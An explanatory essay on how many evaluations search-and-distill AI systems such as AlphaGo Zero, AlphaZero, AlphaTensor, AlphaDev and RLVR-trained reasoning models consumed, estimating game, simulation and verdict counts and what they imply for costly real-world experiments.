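# How many evaluations search-and-distill AI systems have used, and how many real-world testing could supply

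## Search, distillation and what counts as one evaluation

Search-and-distill trains an AI model on the results of its own searches. The model, or generator, proposes a move, a proof, a program or an answer. A search procedure uses extra computation to look for something better, and an evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. Training then adjusts the model to produce the better answer without the search. The next search starts from this improved model, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned board games this way, its AlphaTensor looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, and its AlphaProof wrote mathematical proofs that a computer could check. Reasoning models, the language models that write out long chains of working before they answer, learn through a looser version of the same cycle.

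In all of these cases the evaluator was a computer program, and each additional evaluation took very little time or money. The loop would also be useful in many fields where evaluation requires a real-world test. Testing whether a compound binds to its target, for example, may take days, cost money and give a different result when repeated. Whether the loop could work in these fields depends partly on how many evaluations it uses. Published figures are easy to misread because developers report several different quantities, and researchers working on games and on language models use the same words for different things.

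### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, gave the loop its general form and the name expert iteration. They started from imitation learning, where an apprentice program learns to copy an expert. Normally someone has to supply the expert, and the apprentice can do little better than the play it copies. Anthony and his co-authors instead built the expert out of the apprentice. One iteration runs as follows:

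1. The apprentice, a neural network, plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from those games.
2. In each position the expert, a slow tree search, works out a better choice of move than the apprentice would make at a glance.
3. Training fits a new apprentice to the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice goes back inside the search, where it guides the look-ahead. This makes a stronger expert for the next iteration.

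The pace of learning depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how closely the new apprentice matches the expert it copies. If search doesn't improve on the apprentice's first guess, learning stalls however many games the system plays. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) connects expert iteration to an older family of algorithms, approximate policy iteration. The simplest of these improve the policy one greedy step at a time, while expert iteration searches several moves ahead.

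The 2017 experiments used Hex, a game of connecting opposite edges, on a nine-by-nine board. The researchers trained a network on 400,000 positions that a plain tree search had analysed. Without any look-ahead, the network played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games. Adding the network to the search gave a larger gain, and the guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games. The guided search ran at half the speed, so the fair comparison is with an unguided search given twice the look-ahead, which won only 56% of games against the original unguided search.

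### Tree search in board games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's version of the loop, which uses one network with two outputs. Given a board position, the policy output *p* assigns a probability to each move, and the value output *v* estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Earlier systems often used separate policy and value networks.

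The search is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. One search simulation is one trip down that tree. At each branch, the program favours moves that the policy rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network estimates its value, and the program includes the estimate in the running average for every move along the path. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. The share of simulations that went through each candidate move forms a new set of probabilities, *π*, which is usually a better guide than *p*. The program draws its move from *π*.

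At the end of the game the rules supply the outcome *z*, and training minimises this quantity over the stored positions:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the policy towards what the search found, and the third keeps the network's weights *θ* from growing too large. The second term does the distillation. It doesn't contain the game result, but it depends on results indirectly because the search that produced *π* used value estimates learned from finished games.

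### Groups of rollouts in language models

Reasoning models mostly don't use a search tree. They are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier (a program such as an answer checker or a set of unit tests) marks each attempt right or wrong. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes one training step. The model writes G complete answers to each problem in a batch of B, which makes B × G attempts, and the verifier scores them all. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the updated model moves on to a new batch.

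"Better" here means better than the other attempts at the same problem. In the widely used GRPO algorithm (group relative policy optimization), each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the group uses 16 attempts and 16 verdicts without contributing to the update.

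The search in this loop is repeated sampling, and the expert is the set of samples that scored above the group average. This expert is weaker than a tree search because it can favour answers the model already produces occasionally, but cannot assemble a good answer from partial ones.

### Four quantities in one game of Go

Four different numbers can describe how much a system of this kind consumed.

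- An outcome evaluation is one final verdict, from outside the model, on one complete attempt.
- A search simulation is one step of look-ahead inside a tree search, usually scored by the model's own value estimate.
- A distinct problem is a task with its own checkable answer, counted once however often the system attempts it.
- A training example is one item that the network learns from, such as a board position with its search probabilities and the game's result.

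AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 search simulations for each move in self-play, which took about 0.4 seconds, according to 2024 lecture slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college. A 200-move game of Go therefore contains 320,000 simulations and takes about 80 seconds. It produces one outcome, a win for one side, and 200 positions to learn from. Because Go looks the same when the board is rotated or reflected, AlphaGo Zero turned each position into eight, making 1,600 training examples (the match with the number of simulations per move is a coincidence). The game attempts only one problem, winning at Go from an empty board, and every other game in the run attempts the same one.

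An RLVR run has quite different proportions. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model for 1,000 steps on about 53,000 problems. Each step used 256 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

| Quantity | One 200-move game of Go | One training step of Sheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome evaluations | 1 | 4,096 |
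| Search simulations | 320,000 | 0 |
| Distinct problems | 1 (shared by all games) | up to 256 |
| Training examples | 200 positions, 1,600 with symmetries | 4,096 answers |

Over the whole run, the verifier gave about 4.1 million verdicts, an average of about 77 for each distinct problem. Counting problems instead of verdicts would therefore understate the number of evaluations by a factor of about 77. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* makes a larger error of this kind. It gives AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations per move as a per-game figure, which understates the look-ahead in a 200-move game by a factor of 200.

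Inconsistent terms add to the difficulty. In the Hex work, a "rollout" is the part of a search simulation where the program plays random moves until the game ends. For Gholipour and colleagues, it is a language model's generation of complete answers. From here on, a rollout is one complete attempt sampled from a language model, and a playout is the random finishing of a game. "Simulation" always means a step of tree search. A computer model that stands in for a physical test is called a surrogate, though engineers would also call it a simulation.

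Simulations and outcomes are harder to separate than the Go example suggests. In Anthony and colleagues' first Hex searches, every simulation ended in a playout scored by the rules of Hex, so each was both a search simulation and an outcome evaluation. At 10,000 simulations a position, the 400,000 positions behind their first strong network took about 4 billion finished games, most of them played at random. AlphaGo Zero dropped playouts and relied on its value network. A few simulations near the end of a game still reach a finished position, and AlphaZero's program scores those by the rules, so counting one outcome per game slightly understates how often the search uses the real evaluator. AlphaGo Zero also played matches between each new network and the best one so far, and adopted the new one only if it won by a set margin. Those matches, which AlphaZero dropped, used outcomes in addition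 to those from the self-play games.

### Which number would need an experiment

If each outcome needed a real experiment, which of the four numbers would someone have to pay for?

Real-world tests count as outcome evaluations, but a noisy test may need several repeats to give one verdict as reliable as the result of a Go game.

Search simulations are the difficult case. In Go they took little computation because the value network's estimate replaced the final result, and because the program had the exact rules and could compute the position that follows from any move. A laboratory has at most the first of these advantages. It can train a network to estimate how promising a half-finished synthesis is, but no set of rules gives the exact mixture that results from adding a reagent. Look-ahead must therefore either use a surrogate model, with its errors, or run an experiment at each step. The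 200-move game could thus correspond to one real-world test or to more than 320,000. Without a surrogate, the Hex searches with playouts would need even more experiments per simulation, because each simulation ran to the end of the game.

Supplying distinct problems is a separate difficulty from making more attempts at each one. Go systems needed only one problem, the game itself. An RLVR run needs thousands, each with an answer that a verifier can check. When answers must be tested in the real world, a new problem may require a new disease target or a new machine. How far extra attempts at old problems can replace new ones is an empirical question.

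Training examples are much easier to produce than evaluations. Rotating a Go board, for instance, gives a new example without another game. Sheng and colleagues have stronger evidence, from an experiment that separates finding good answers from learning them. They saved every rollout from their training run, then went back to the original untrained model and trained it to imitate the saved answers in order, including the wrong ones, with no verdicts on which were right. On four benchmarks, this student stayed within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original learning curve on average. Training repeatedly on only the final step's 4,096 answers, a thousandth of those saved, brought it within one point of the original run's final performance on the three benchmarks reported for that model. A smaller model trained on easier arithmetic problems needed the answers from the last 50 steps to come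 as close.

They interpret the result as showing that much of the computing effort in reinforcement learning goes into discovering a better distribution of answers, and that comparatively little is needed to learn it. For a loop with expensive tests, this is encouraging only about the distillation step. The final 4,096 answers were worth copying because they came from a model shaped by some 4 million earlier verdicts. Someone running real experiments would still need those verdicts, or a way to manage with fewer. The experiment also used small models on tasks with exact verifiers, so it provides no direct evidence about noisy ones.

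Gholipour and colleagues divide a training step into generating rollouts, scoring them, updating the model and copying the new weights back to the machines that generate rollouts. They cite measurements in which generation takes from roughly 70% to over 90% of the step; in their own smaller tests it took 49% and 58%. Scoring can already hold up a step when it involves running software tests. If it required a two-day assay, it would take far longer than the other stages, and the time a run takes, unlike its cost, would depend on the number of rounds as much as the number of tests. A round is one batch of evaluations whose results are all in before anyone chooses the next batch. Sheng and colleagues' run had 1,000 rounds, which would take 19 years at one round a week, even in a laboratory that could run all 4,096 tests in each round side by side.

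### Five kinds of evidence

The developers' own counts are the most direct evidence of how many verdicts these loops use. They show how many a successful run used, but it may have needed fewer, because developers who can get verdicts very easily have little reason to limit them. If another team's later system reaches similar strength with fewer games, the original number was not the minimum. But later teams already know that the method works and roughly which settings to try, and a rerun in the same game still has that game's perfect rules.

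Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by holding the total number of rollouts fixed while changing the number of distinct problems. Researchers usually run them on small models with computer verifiers, so applying the results to a frontier system or a wet laboratory requires assuming that they still hold there. Theory can set an upper limit on how much information a single verdict from any source can convey, but how close an actual system comes to that limit has to be measured.

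Finally, only observation of real laboratories, robots and products can show how many tests people can run in a year, at what price and with how much noise. Few of these operations train a large generator on their results as AlphaZero did, so their records are much better evidence of how many real-world evaluations are available than of what a search-and-distill system would achieve with them.

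## Published counts for board games: AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's published counts cover six training runs of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and range from 4.9 million games to 140 million. The smallest and largest counts both come from Go runs with 700,000 training steps. The system trained on 140 million games won only 61% of the games in a match against the one trained on 4.9 million. The number of games in a run therefore depended heavily on the developers' choices, not only on how hard the game was to learn.

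### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes two training runs of AlphaGo Zero, each starting from random play. The shorter run took about three days and generated 4.9 million games of self-play, with 1,600 search simulations before each move. The network was updated in 700,000 steps, each using a mini-batch of 2,048 positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. That makes 1.4 billion draws, or about 290 per game, so training used each position in a 200-move game about 1.5 times on average.

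The longer run took about 40 days, with a network roughly twice as deep. It generated 29 million games and made 3.1 million updates of the same size. DeepMind compared AlphaGo Zero with earlier programs on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, rated 3,739. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and later beat top professionals 60–0 online, rated 4,858. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 and beat Master by 89 games to 11. The network and the length of the run both changed, so these ratings don't show how much the extra 24 million games contributed.

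The same tournament included AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search. It rated 3,055, just below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015. After 29 million games, distillation had produced a network that could play at about that level, and search during play added the other 2,130 points. That search relied on the exact rules of Go, so researchers in a field without an exact simulator couldn't expect the same gain.

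Self-play ran in batches of 25,000 games, each played by the best network at the time. At that size, the three-day run had about 196 batches and the 40-day run about 1,160. These batches only roughly match rounds as defined in the previous section, because self-play, training and testing all ran at the same time.

Some of the 4.9 million games also may not count as outcome evaluations in the strict sense of a verdict from outside the model. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that its own search rated as clearly lost. It turned resignation off in 10% of games and played them to the end to measure how often it would have resigned a game it could have won. It set the threshold to keep such errors below 5%. Silver and colleagues don't report how many games ended by resignation. The roughly 490,000 games played with resignation off were certainly scored under the rules of Go, as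 was an unknown share of the rest.

This arrangement resembles a surrogate with spot checks, in which the model's own estimate settles most cases and a sample of real outcomes is used to check it. It is an encouraging but limited precedent for expensive tests. A lopsided Go position late in a game is about the easiest kind for a value network to judge, and the program had to play most of the game to reach it.

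### Matches between old and new networks

AlphaGo Zero also played games to check whether training had improved it. Every 1,000 training steps, the program saved a copy of the new network and played it against the best network so far in a 400-game match, again with 1,600 simulations a move. The new network replaced the best one in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of the match games.

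At one match per saved copy, the three-day run needed 700 matches, or 280,000 games, which adds nearly 6% to the 4.9 million. The 40-day run needed about 1.24 million such games, a little over 4% of its total.

The 55% threshold was meant to avoid promoting a network because of luck. If two networks are equally strong, the share of wins in 400 games has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so 55% is two standard errors above an even score. An equal challenger would pass only about 2% of the time. But networks that were only slightly better also usually failed. A network whose true win rate was 52% would pass roughly one match in ten, and detecting that two-point advantage with the same confidence would take about 2,500 games.

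Each of those verdicts was perfectly accurate. The noise came from the variation in results between two players of similar strength, and it would remain even in a laboratory with flawless instruments. Testing whether a newly trained generator proposes better experiments than the old one would therefore require more experiments than training alone. AlphaZero always played with its latest network and still succeeded, so a run can succeed without such matches, but this doesn't show what AlphaGo Zero would have lost by leaving them out.

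The published totals exclude some games. DeepMind chose AlphaGo Zero's search settings with an automated optimisation that used a network from a preliminary run. For the 40-day run, it repeated the optimisation with the network from the three-day run. DeepMind also compared network designs using the final 2 million games of a separate run. AlphaZero kept most of the resulting settings, so it benefited from games that its own count leaves out.

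### AlphaZero's chess, shogi and Go

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, 24 million of shogi (Japanese chess) and 21 million of Go, according to the 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. All three runs used 800 simulations a move, half as many as AlphaGo Zero, and 700,000 training steps. Each step used 4,096 positions, twice as many as AlphaGo Zero. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go, with 5,000 of Google's TPUs (chips designed for neural networks) generating the games.

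The chess count is high partly because chess moves were quick. The 800 simulations for each move took 40 milliseconds in chess, 80 in shogi and 200 in Go. All three runs had the same number of training steps, so the chips completed more games in a run when moves were faster. The larger total for chess is therefore not evidence that chess was harder to learn than Go.

The Go figures changed a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the peer-reviewed version in *Science*. It gives the same training times for chess and shogi as the 2017 version, but 13 days for Go. Yamashita compared the two versions of the table in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a computer Go mailing list in March 2019. The number of Go games had risen from 21 million to 140 million, but the number of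 steps and the simulations per move had stayed the same. Yamashita asked whether the new figures were a typing error.

The *Science* paper's figures for Go, 13 days and 140 million games, are probably not errors. DeepMind's *AlphaZero* announcement also gives 13 days, and the *Science* paper changes the Go results too, moving the point at which AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee from step 165,000 to step 74,000. If each of the 5,000 chips played one game at a time and took 0.2 seconds per move, they would make 28 billion moves in 13 days. That is 200 moves for each of the 140 million games, a plausible length for Go.

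DeepMind most likely ran the Go training again, with many more self-play games per training step. Self-play slowed somewhat, from about 620,000 games an hour to about 450,000, but training slowed far more, from about 21,000 steps an hour to 2,200. The *Science* paper lists 16 chips for training the networks, down from 64 in the preprint, but that alone can't explain the slowdown, since chess and shogi training took as long as before. The main text gives no reason for the change.

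| Run | Self-play games | Training steps | Positions per step | Positions drawn per game (average) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, shorter run | 4.9 million | 700,000 | 2,048 | 290 | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, longer run | 29 million | 3.1 million | 2,048 | 220 | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 700,000 | 4,096 | 65 | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 700,000 | 4,096 | 120 | 12 hours |
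| AlphaZero, Go (2017) | 21 million | 700,000 | 4,096 | 140 | 34 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go (2018) | 140 million | 700,000 | 4,096 | 20 | 13 days |

The fifth column gives the number of positions used in training per game, which varies more than tenfold. In the 2018 Go run, the network learned from about 20 positions per game on average, so if games lasted 200 moves, at least nine in ten positions were never used in training. The searches at those positions still helped to finish the game and produce its result, but a developer who had to pay for each result would be unlikely to train on so few positions per game.

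It's hard to tell how much the additional 119 million games improved AlphaZero. The 2017 version won 60 games out of 100 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, and the 2018 version, which used nearly seven times as many games, won 61% against the same opponent. These two scores could easily miss a modest gain in strength, because a 100-game match has a standard error of about five percentage points and the time controls changed from one minute a move to three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move.

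AlphaGo Zero needed fewer games because it trained on the eight rotations and reflections of each board position, which AlphaZero did not do. Its 4.9 million games therefore supplied as many positions as 39 million games would have without the symmetries. A rotated game is less informative than a new one, so the symmetries reduced the number of games needed by less than a factor of eight. The size of the reduction can't be calculated from the two systems' game counts because the systems differ in too many other ways.

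### Games before passing a reference opponent

All of the totals so far are for the end of training, but readers often want the number of games a system had played when it first became superhuman. AlphaGo Zero played about five million games in its whole three-day run. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 of the 72 hours, so if it produced games at a steady rate, it had played about 2.5 million by then. A summary of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* on INSPIRE, a database of physics literature, mistakenly gives the five million total as the number of games AlphaGo Zero took to reach superhuman level.

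The same method works for AlphaZero, using the fraction of training steps completed. The reference opponents are Stockfish, which won the 2016 computer chess championship, and Elmo, which won the 2017 computer shogi championship.

| Run | Reference opponent | When training first passed it | Estimated games by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, shorter run | AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours of 72 | 2.5 million |
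| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | step 300,000 of 700,000 | 19 million |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | step 110,000 of 700,000 | 3.8 million |
| AlphaZero, Go (2017) | AlphaGo Lee | step 165,000 of 700,000 | 5 million |
| AlphaZero, Go (2018) | AlphaGo Lee | step 74,000 of 700,000 | 15 million |

Estimates based on training hours are similar to those based on steps. The 2017 Go run passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 of its 34 hours, which again implies 5 million games. The 2018 run passed it 30 hours into 13 days of training, which implies 13 or 14 million. This agreement shows that training steps came at a fairly even pace, but games may not have, because early games between near-random players could have been much longer or shorter than later ones. A change in average game length would change all of the estimates.

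The opponents also differed in how far they exceeded the best human players. AlphaGo Lee was only somewhat stronger than the best human, so passing it is a reasonable marker of superhuman Go. Elmo is a similar marker for shogi, because shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions. Chess programs, however, had been ahead of people for two decades. AlphaZero must have passed the best human players well before it reached Stockfish, so 19 million overestimates the number of games it took to become superhuman at chess.

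The two AlphaZero Go runs are the most informative comparison here because both had to overtake the same opponent, AlphaGo Lee. The later run did so in fewer than half as many training steps but needed about three times as many games. More new games per step seem to have made each step more useful. A laboratory would instead want to train more on each result, as the 2017 run did. However, neither run was designed to test this, and DeepMind may have changed other settings between them.

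### Search simulations in a whole run

The number of simulations in a run is the number of games, times the moves per game, times the simulations per move. Silver and colleagues don't report an average game length for AlphaGo Zero. At 200 moves a game, the three-day run comes to

4.9 million × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 1.6 trillion simulations.

An average of 150 moves per game would give 1.2 trillion simulations, and 300 moves would give 2.4 trillion. The program cut off games at 722 moves, and many others ended early by resignation. AlphaGo Zero had run about 0.8 trillion simulations by the time it surpassed AlphaGo Lee. The 40-day run comes to about 9 trillion, again assuming an average of 200 moves per game.

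Discover treats the 1,600 simulations as a per-game count, which would put the three-day run at only 7.8 billion simulations. Anyone using that figure to estimate how many steps look-ahead would take without a good surrogate would mistake a trillion-step search for a billion-step one.

AlphaZero's total can be estimated from the time per move, without guessing the length of a game. At 40 milliseconds a move, 5,000 chips could play about 4 billion moves of chess in nine hours. That implies 92 moves per game, counting both players' moves, and about 3.2 trillion simulations. The same calculation gives 2.2 trillion for shogi, 2.4 trillion for the 2017 Go run and 22 trillion for the 2018 one. These figures assume that each chip was always playing exactly one game, so they could be far off, but the implied game lengths of 92 to 200 moves are all plausible.

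The self-play games in the three-day AlphaGo Zero run would have taken about 12 years if a single machine had played them one after another at 0.4 seconds a move. DeepMind finished them in three days by playing the equivalent of some 1,500 games at once. Nearly all of the self-play computation went into search, and determining the winner of a finished game took a trivial amount.

### Why the totals are not minimum requirements

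DeepMind ran AlphaZero for 700,000 steps in every game, however early it overtook its opponent. The shogi run passed Elmo less than a sixth of the way through, then played another 20 million games. Other teams later reached similar strength in Go with fewer games. DeepMind's totals therefore probably include many more games than were needed, which matters when using them to calibrate estimates for unpublished systems.

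The evaluator also gave an exact result for every game. People playing Go stop when both sides agree that the boundaries are settled, and ordinary scoring can be ambiguous if a program stops sooner. DeepMind therefore used Tromp–Taylor scoring during training, a version of the rules that assigns a definite result to any final position. DeepMind could remove the ambiguity by choosing how to define a win, but chemists can't settle whether a compound binds to its target by choosing a definition.

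The ease of getting game results also affected the design. Choosing moves took most of the computation in a game, so the developers resigned lost games early and, in AlphaZero, halved the number of simulations per move. They had no similar reason to limit the number of results. If each result had cost a thousand dollars and taken a week to arrive, a sensible team would have searched longer before each move, trained more on every finished game and relied more on human games at the start. AlphaGo Zero's comparison suggests that human games would have reduced the number of results needed at first. A network trained to imitate human players began ahead of the self-taught one, which overtook it within 24 hours, or about 1.6 million games. None of the six runs shows how few results such a team would have needed.

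## Algorithm discovery: AlphaTensor and the estimation of unpublished counts

DeepMind published game totals for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, but not for AlphaTensor, which used the same kind of search to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. AlphaTensor's published settings imply about 17 million games in one training run, and the true number could be several times higher. Later systems that search for computer programs have tried between 25,600 and 31 trillion candidates.

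### TensorGame

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to do it with seven and some extra additions. His method also works on larger matrices divided into blocks, so the saving grows with matrix size. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such methods into a single-player game called TensorGame.

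The game starts from a tensor, here a three-dimensional grid of zeros and ones that records which products of entries go into which entry of the answer. On each move the player chooses three vectors, *u*, *v* and *w*, and the program subtracts their outer product from the grid:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

The outer product is a grid whose entry at position (i, j, k) is uᵢvⱼwₖ. Each move corresponds to one multiplication in the finished algorithm. If the remaining grid is all zeros after R moves, those moves make up a correct algorithm with R multiplications that needs no testing. The player loses one point per move. A player who runs out of moves also gets a penalty based on how hard the remaining grid would be to clear.

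AlphaTensor chooses its moves using a neural network and a tree search adapted from AlphaZero. Most versions of interest have more than a trillion possible moves, so the network samples only a few dozen at each new position. DeepMind trained one agent on all matrix sizes up to 5×5. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, it found an algorithm with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for applying Strassen's method twice. In ordinary arithmetic, it only matched the 49 for 4×4 matrices, but it reduced the number of multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76.

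### What DeepMind reported

The paper and its supplement, also by Fawzi and colleagues, give these training settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Synthetic training pairs | 5 million |
| Training iterations | 600,000 |
| Positions per iteration | 2,048 |
| Actors (processes playing games) | 1,600 |
| Random bases | typically 100,000 |
| Time to converge | about a week |
| Search simulations per move | 200 for the first 50,000 iterations, then 800 |
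| Maximum moves per game | 125 |
| Share of training from self-play | 10% for the first 10,000 iterations, then 70% |
| Times training may use one position | at most 1 |

A basis is a way of writing the starting tensor. Changing the basis changes the numbers in the grid but not the number of moves needed to clear it, and a solution in one basis converts easily to any other. Playing in many bases therefore gives the agent many ways to reach the same answer but doesn't add distinct problems. There are at most 125 of those, one for each combination of matrix dimensions from 1 to 5.

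Neither document gives the number of games, moves or simulations in a run.

### Estimating the number of games

The number of games follows approximately from

games ≈ P ÷ (m × k)

where *P* is the number of self-play positions used in training, *m* is the average number of moves per game, and *k* is the average number of times training used each position. If training skipped some positions, *k* can be less than 1.

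AlphaTensor's training used 2,048 positions in each of 600,000 iterations, or 1.23 billion in total, but many came from synthetic pairs. Self-play supplied 10% of the 20 million positions in the first 10,000 iterations and 70% of the 1.21 billion after that, so *P* is about 848 million. Another 5% of the later positions were repeats from a store of the agent's 1,000 best games, so they required no new play.

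Game length is harder to estimate. The best solutions take 7 moves for 2×2 matrices, 23 for 3×3, 49 for 4×4 in ordinary arithmetic and 96 for 5×5 modulo 2. AlphaTensor drew its matrix sizes at random, so perfect play would have averaged well under 96 moves. Early games were played weakly, though, and must often have reached the limit of 125. If games averaged 50 moves and training used every position once, the run contained 848 million ÷ 50, or about 17 million games. An average of 35 moves would give 24 million, and 125 would give 6.8 million.

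The assumption that *k* equals 1 can be checked on runs with published totals. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run drew 1.43 billion positions, which at 200 moves a game implies 7.2 million games, nearly 50% more than the actual 4.9 million. AlphaZero's chess run drew 2.87 billion, which at 92 moves a game implies 31 million games, about 30% below the actual 44 million. The chess test is partly circular, because the 92-move figure was inferred from the published total. Game lengths of 80 or 120 moves would put the estimate 19% or 46% too low. On these two runs, the method is accurate to within a factor of about 1.5, or 2 if the game length is a poor guess.

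A factor of 1.5 either way gives a range of 11 to 25 million games for AlphaTensor. However, the 2018 AlphaZero Go run is a reason not to rely on that range. Training in that run drew 2.87 billion positions, which implies 14 million games, but this is only a tenth of the published total because training skipped most of the positions.

AlphaTensor's settings rule out one of these two errors. The estimate for AlphaGo Zero was too high because training used each position about 1.5 times, but AlphaTensor's training could use each position at most once. Its actors might still have produced many positions that training never used, as in the 2018 Go run. If the unused share was as large as in that run, AlphaTensor played 170 million games.

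The hardware makes that less likely. Over a week, 1,600 actors have about 970 million seconds in total, so each had to supply a position every 1.1 seconds just to meet the training demand. Playing 170 million games of 50 moves would require a move every 0.11 seconds from each actor, about twice AlphaZero's pace in Go. This is only a rough check, because AlphaTensor had newer chips but a slower kind of network, and an actor may have played several games at once.

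The order of moves in TensorGame doesn't matter, so DeepMind made an extra training example from each finished game by swapping its last move with another. If these extra examples counted towards the self-play share, they could have supplied up to half of the 848 million positions, which would lower the estimate to as few as 8.5 million games.

Estimating the number of simulations doesn't require knowing how long the games were. About 59 million of the self-play positions come from the period when AlphaTensor ran 200 simulations a move, and 788 million from the period when it ran 800. That makes 0.64 trillion simulations, or more if some positions went unused, which is less than half of AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 trillion. The AlphaTensor figures are all for one run, and Fawzi and colleagues drew their published results from several.

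### Training pairs that needed no search

Building a tensor from given factors is simple arithmetic, although finding the factors of a given tensor is very hard. DeepMind's program chose random vectors, added up their outer products, and stored the resulting tensor with the vectors that produced it. Each pair is a solved game of TensorGame, obtained without playing it. Multiplying two large primes similarly produces a hard factoring problem with a known answer.

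The number of vector triples in each pair was uniformly random up to a limit. If that limit was the 125 moves allowed in a game, the 5 million pairs contained about 315 million positions. The training schedule drew about 320 million positions from these pairs, so it used each position roughly once.

The random tensors don't closely resemble matrix multiplication, and their stored solutions aren't always the shortest, but training on these synthetic pairs greatly improved the results. Fawzi and colleagues repeated the search for a 4×4 algorithm in ordinary arithmetic with parts of the system removed. Without synthetic pairs, the best algorithm used 64 multiplications, the same as the schoolbook method. With synthetic pairs but no self-play, the best used 60, and with the full system it used 49. The 17 million games were therefore not enough by themselves, and a field without an equivalent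 source of solved examples might need many more games.

Such a source works only when researchers can compute the problem exactly from the answer. Chemists can sometimes do something similar, for instance by calculating an approximate spectrum from a known molecule and training a network to recover the molecule from it. When only an experiment can show what a recipe produces, every training pair requires an experiment.

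### Measured runtime as the reward

An algorithm with fewer multiplications isn't always faster, because additions and moving data also take time. In a variant of the project, DeepMind rewarded AlphaTensor for speed on a particular device, either an Nvidia V100 GPU or a Google TPU. Whenever a game ended in a correct algorithm that qualified for timing, the program compiled it, ran it on the target chip and added a bonus for its speed relative to Strassen's method, so the training loop included a noisy physical measurement.

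At first, one algorithm's measured advantage over Strassen's method varied from 4% to 11.6% across repeated timings, mainly because the GPU's clock speed kept changing. DeepMind therefore timed the new algorithm and Strassen's method one after the other and recorded the ratio, since the clock speed was likely to be similar for both. Each benchmark result was the median of four such ratios. Each ratio compared six multiplications by one method with six by the other, so a benchmark contained 48 timed multiplications, plus six to warm up the chip.

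The system benchmarked most candidate algorithms on one machine, but used 2 machines for those that beat 75% of earlier algorithms, 5 for those that beat 90%, and 17 for those that beat 95%. If new candidates were spread evenly across these ranks, they would average 2.15 benchmarks each, and the top 5% would account for about 40% of the benchmarks. As the agent improved, more of its candidates would have ranked highly and the average would have risen.

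DeepMind also limited how often it needed the chip. It turned on the speed reward only late in training, after the agent had learned to find short algorithms. A second part of the network learned to predict the benchmark result, and the tree search used these predictions because real timings would have slowed it too much. DeepMind used real measurements to score finished games.

Fawzi and colleagues don't report how many benchmarks were run in training. Any estimate depends on how often the agent played in the original basis, since only those games qualified for timing. Under the standard settings, that was about 0.2% of games (the supplement gives both 250 in 100,000 and 0.0017, which don't quite agree). If the variant also played 17 million games, between 29,000 and 43,000 would have been eligible, and fewer would have been timed because the speed reward started late and some games failed.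 If the variant used only the original basis, the total could be in the millions. The only published count is 100,000 benchmarks of a single algorithm, run to study the noise.

The measurements improved the result. On a TPU, the algorithm tuned for matrices of size 8,192 was 10.3% faster than the standard method at that size, compared with 6.6% for Strassen's method. At size 16,384, the same algorithm was 11.2% faster than the standard method, and one tuned for that size was 13.5% faster.

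### AlphaDev's 12 million programs

DeepMind followed AlphaTensor with AlphaDev, which looked for faster routines for sorting short lists. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes another single-player game, in which each move adds one low-level processor instruction to a program. The evaluator runs the program on test inputs and checks whether the output is sorted. As in AlphaTensor, the network learns from games guided by tree search.

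AlphaDev explored at most 12 million programs before converging on its best solution. Mankowitz and colleagues compared it with AlphaDev-S, a version that makes random edits to a program and usually keeps the improvements, without training a network. Given at least as much computing power and time, AlphaDev-S explored up to 31 trillion programs but did worse than AlphaDev when both started from nothing. Learning seems to have let AlphaDev evaluate far fewer programs by using more computation on each.

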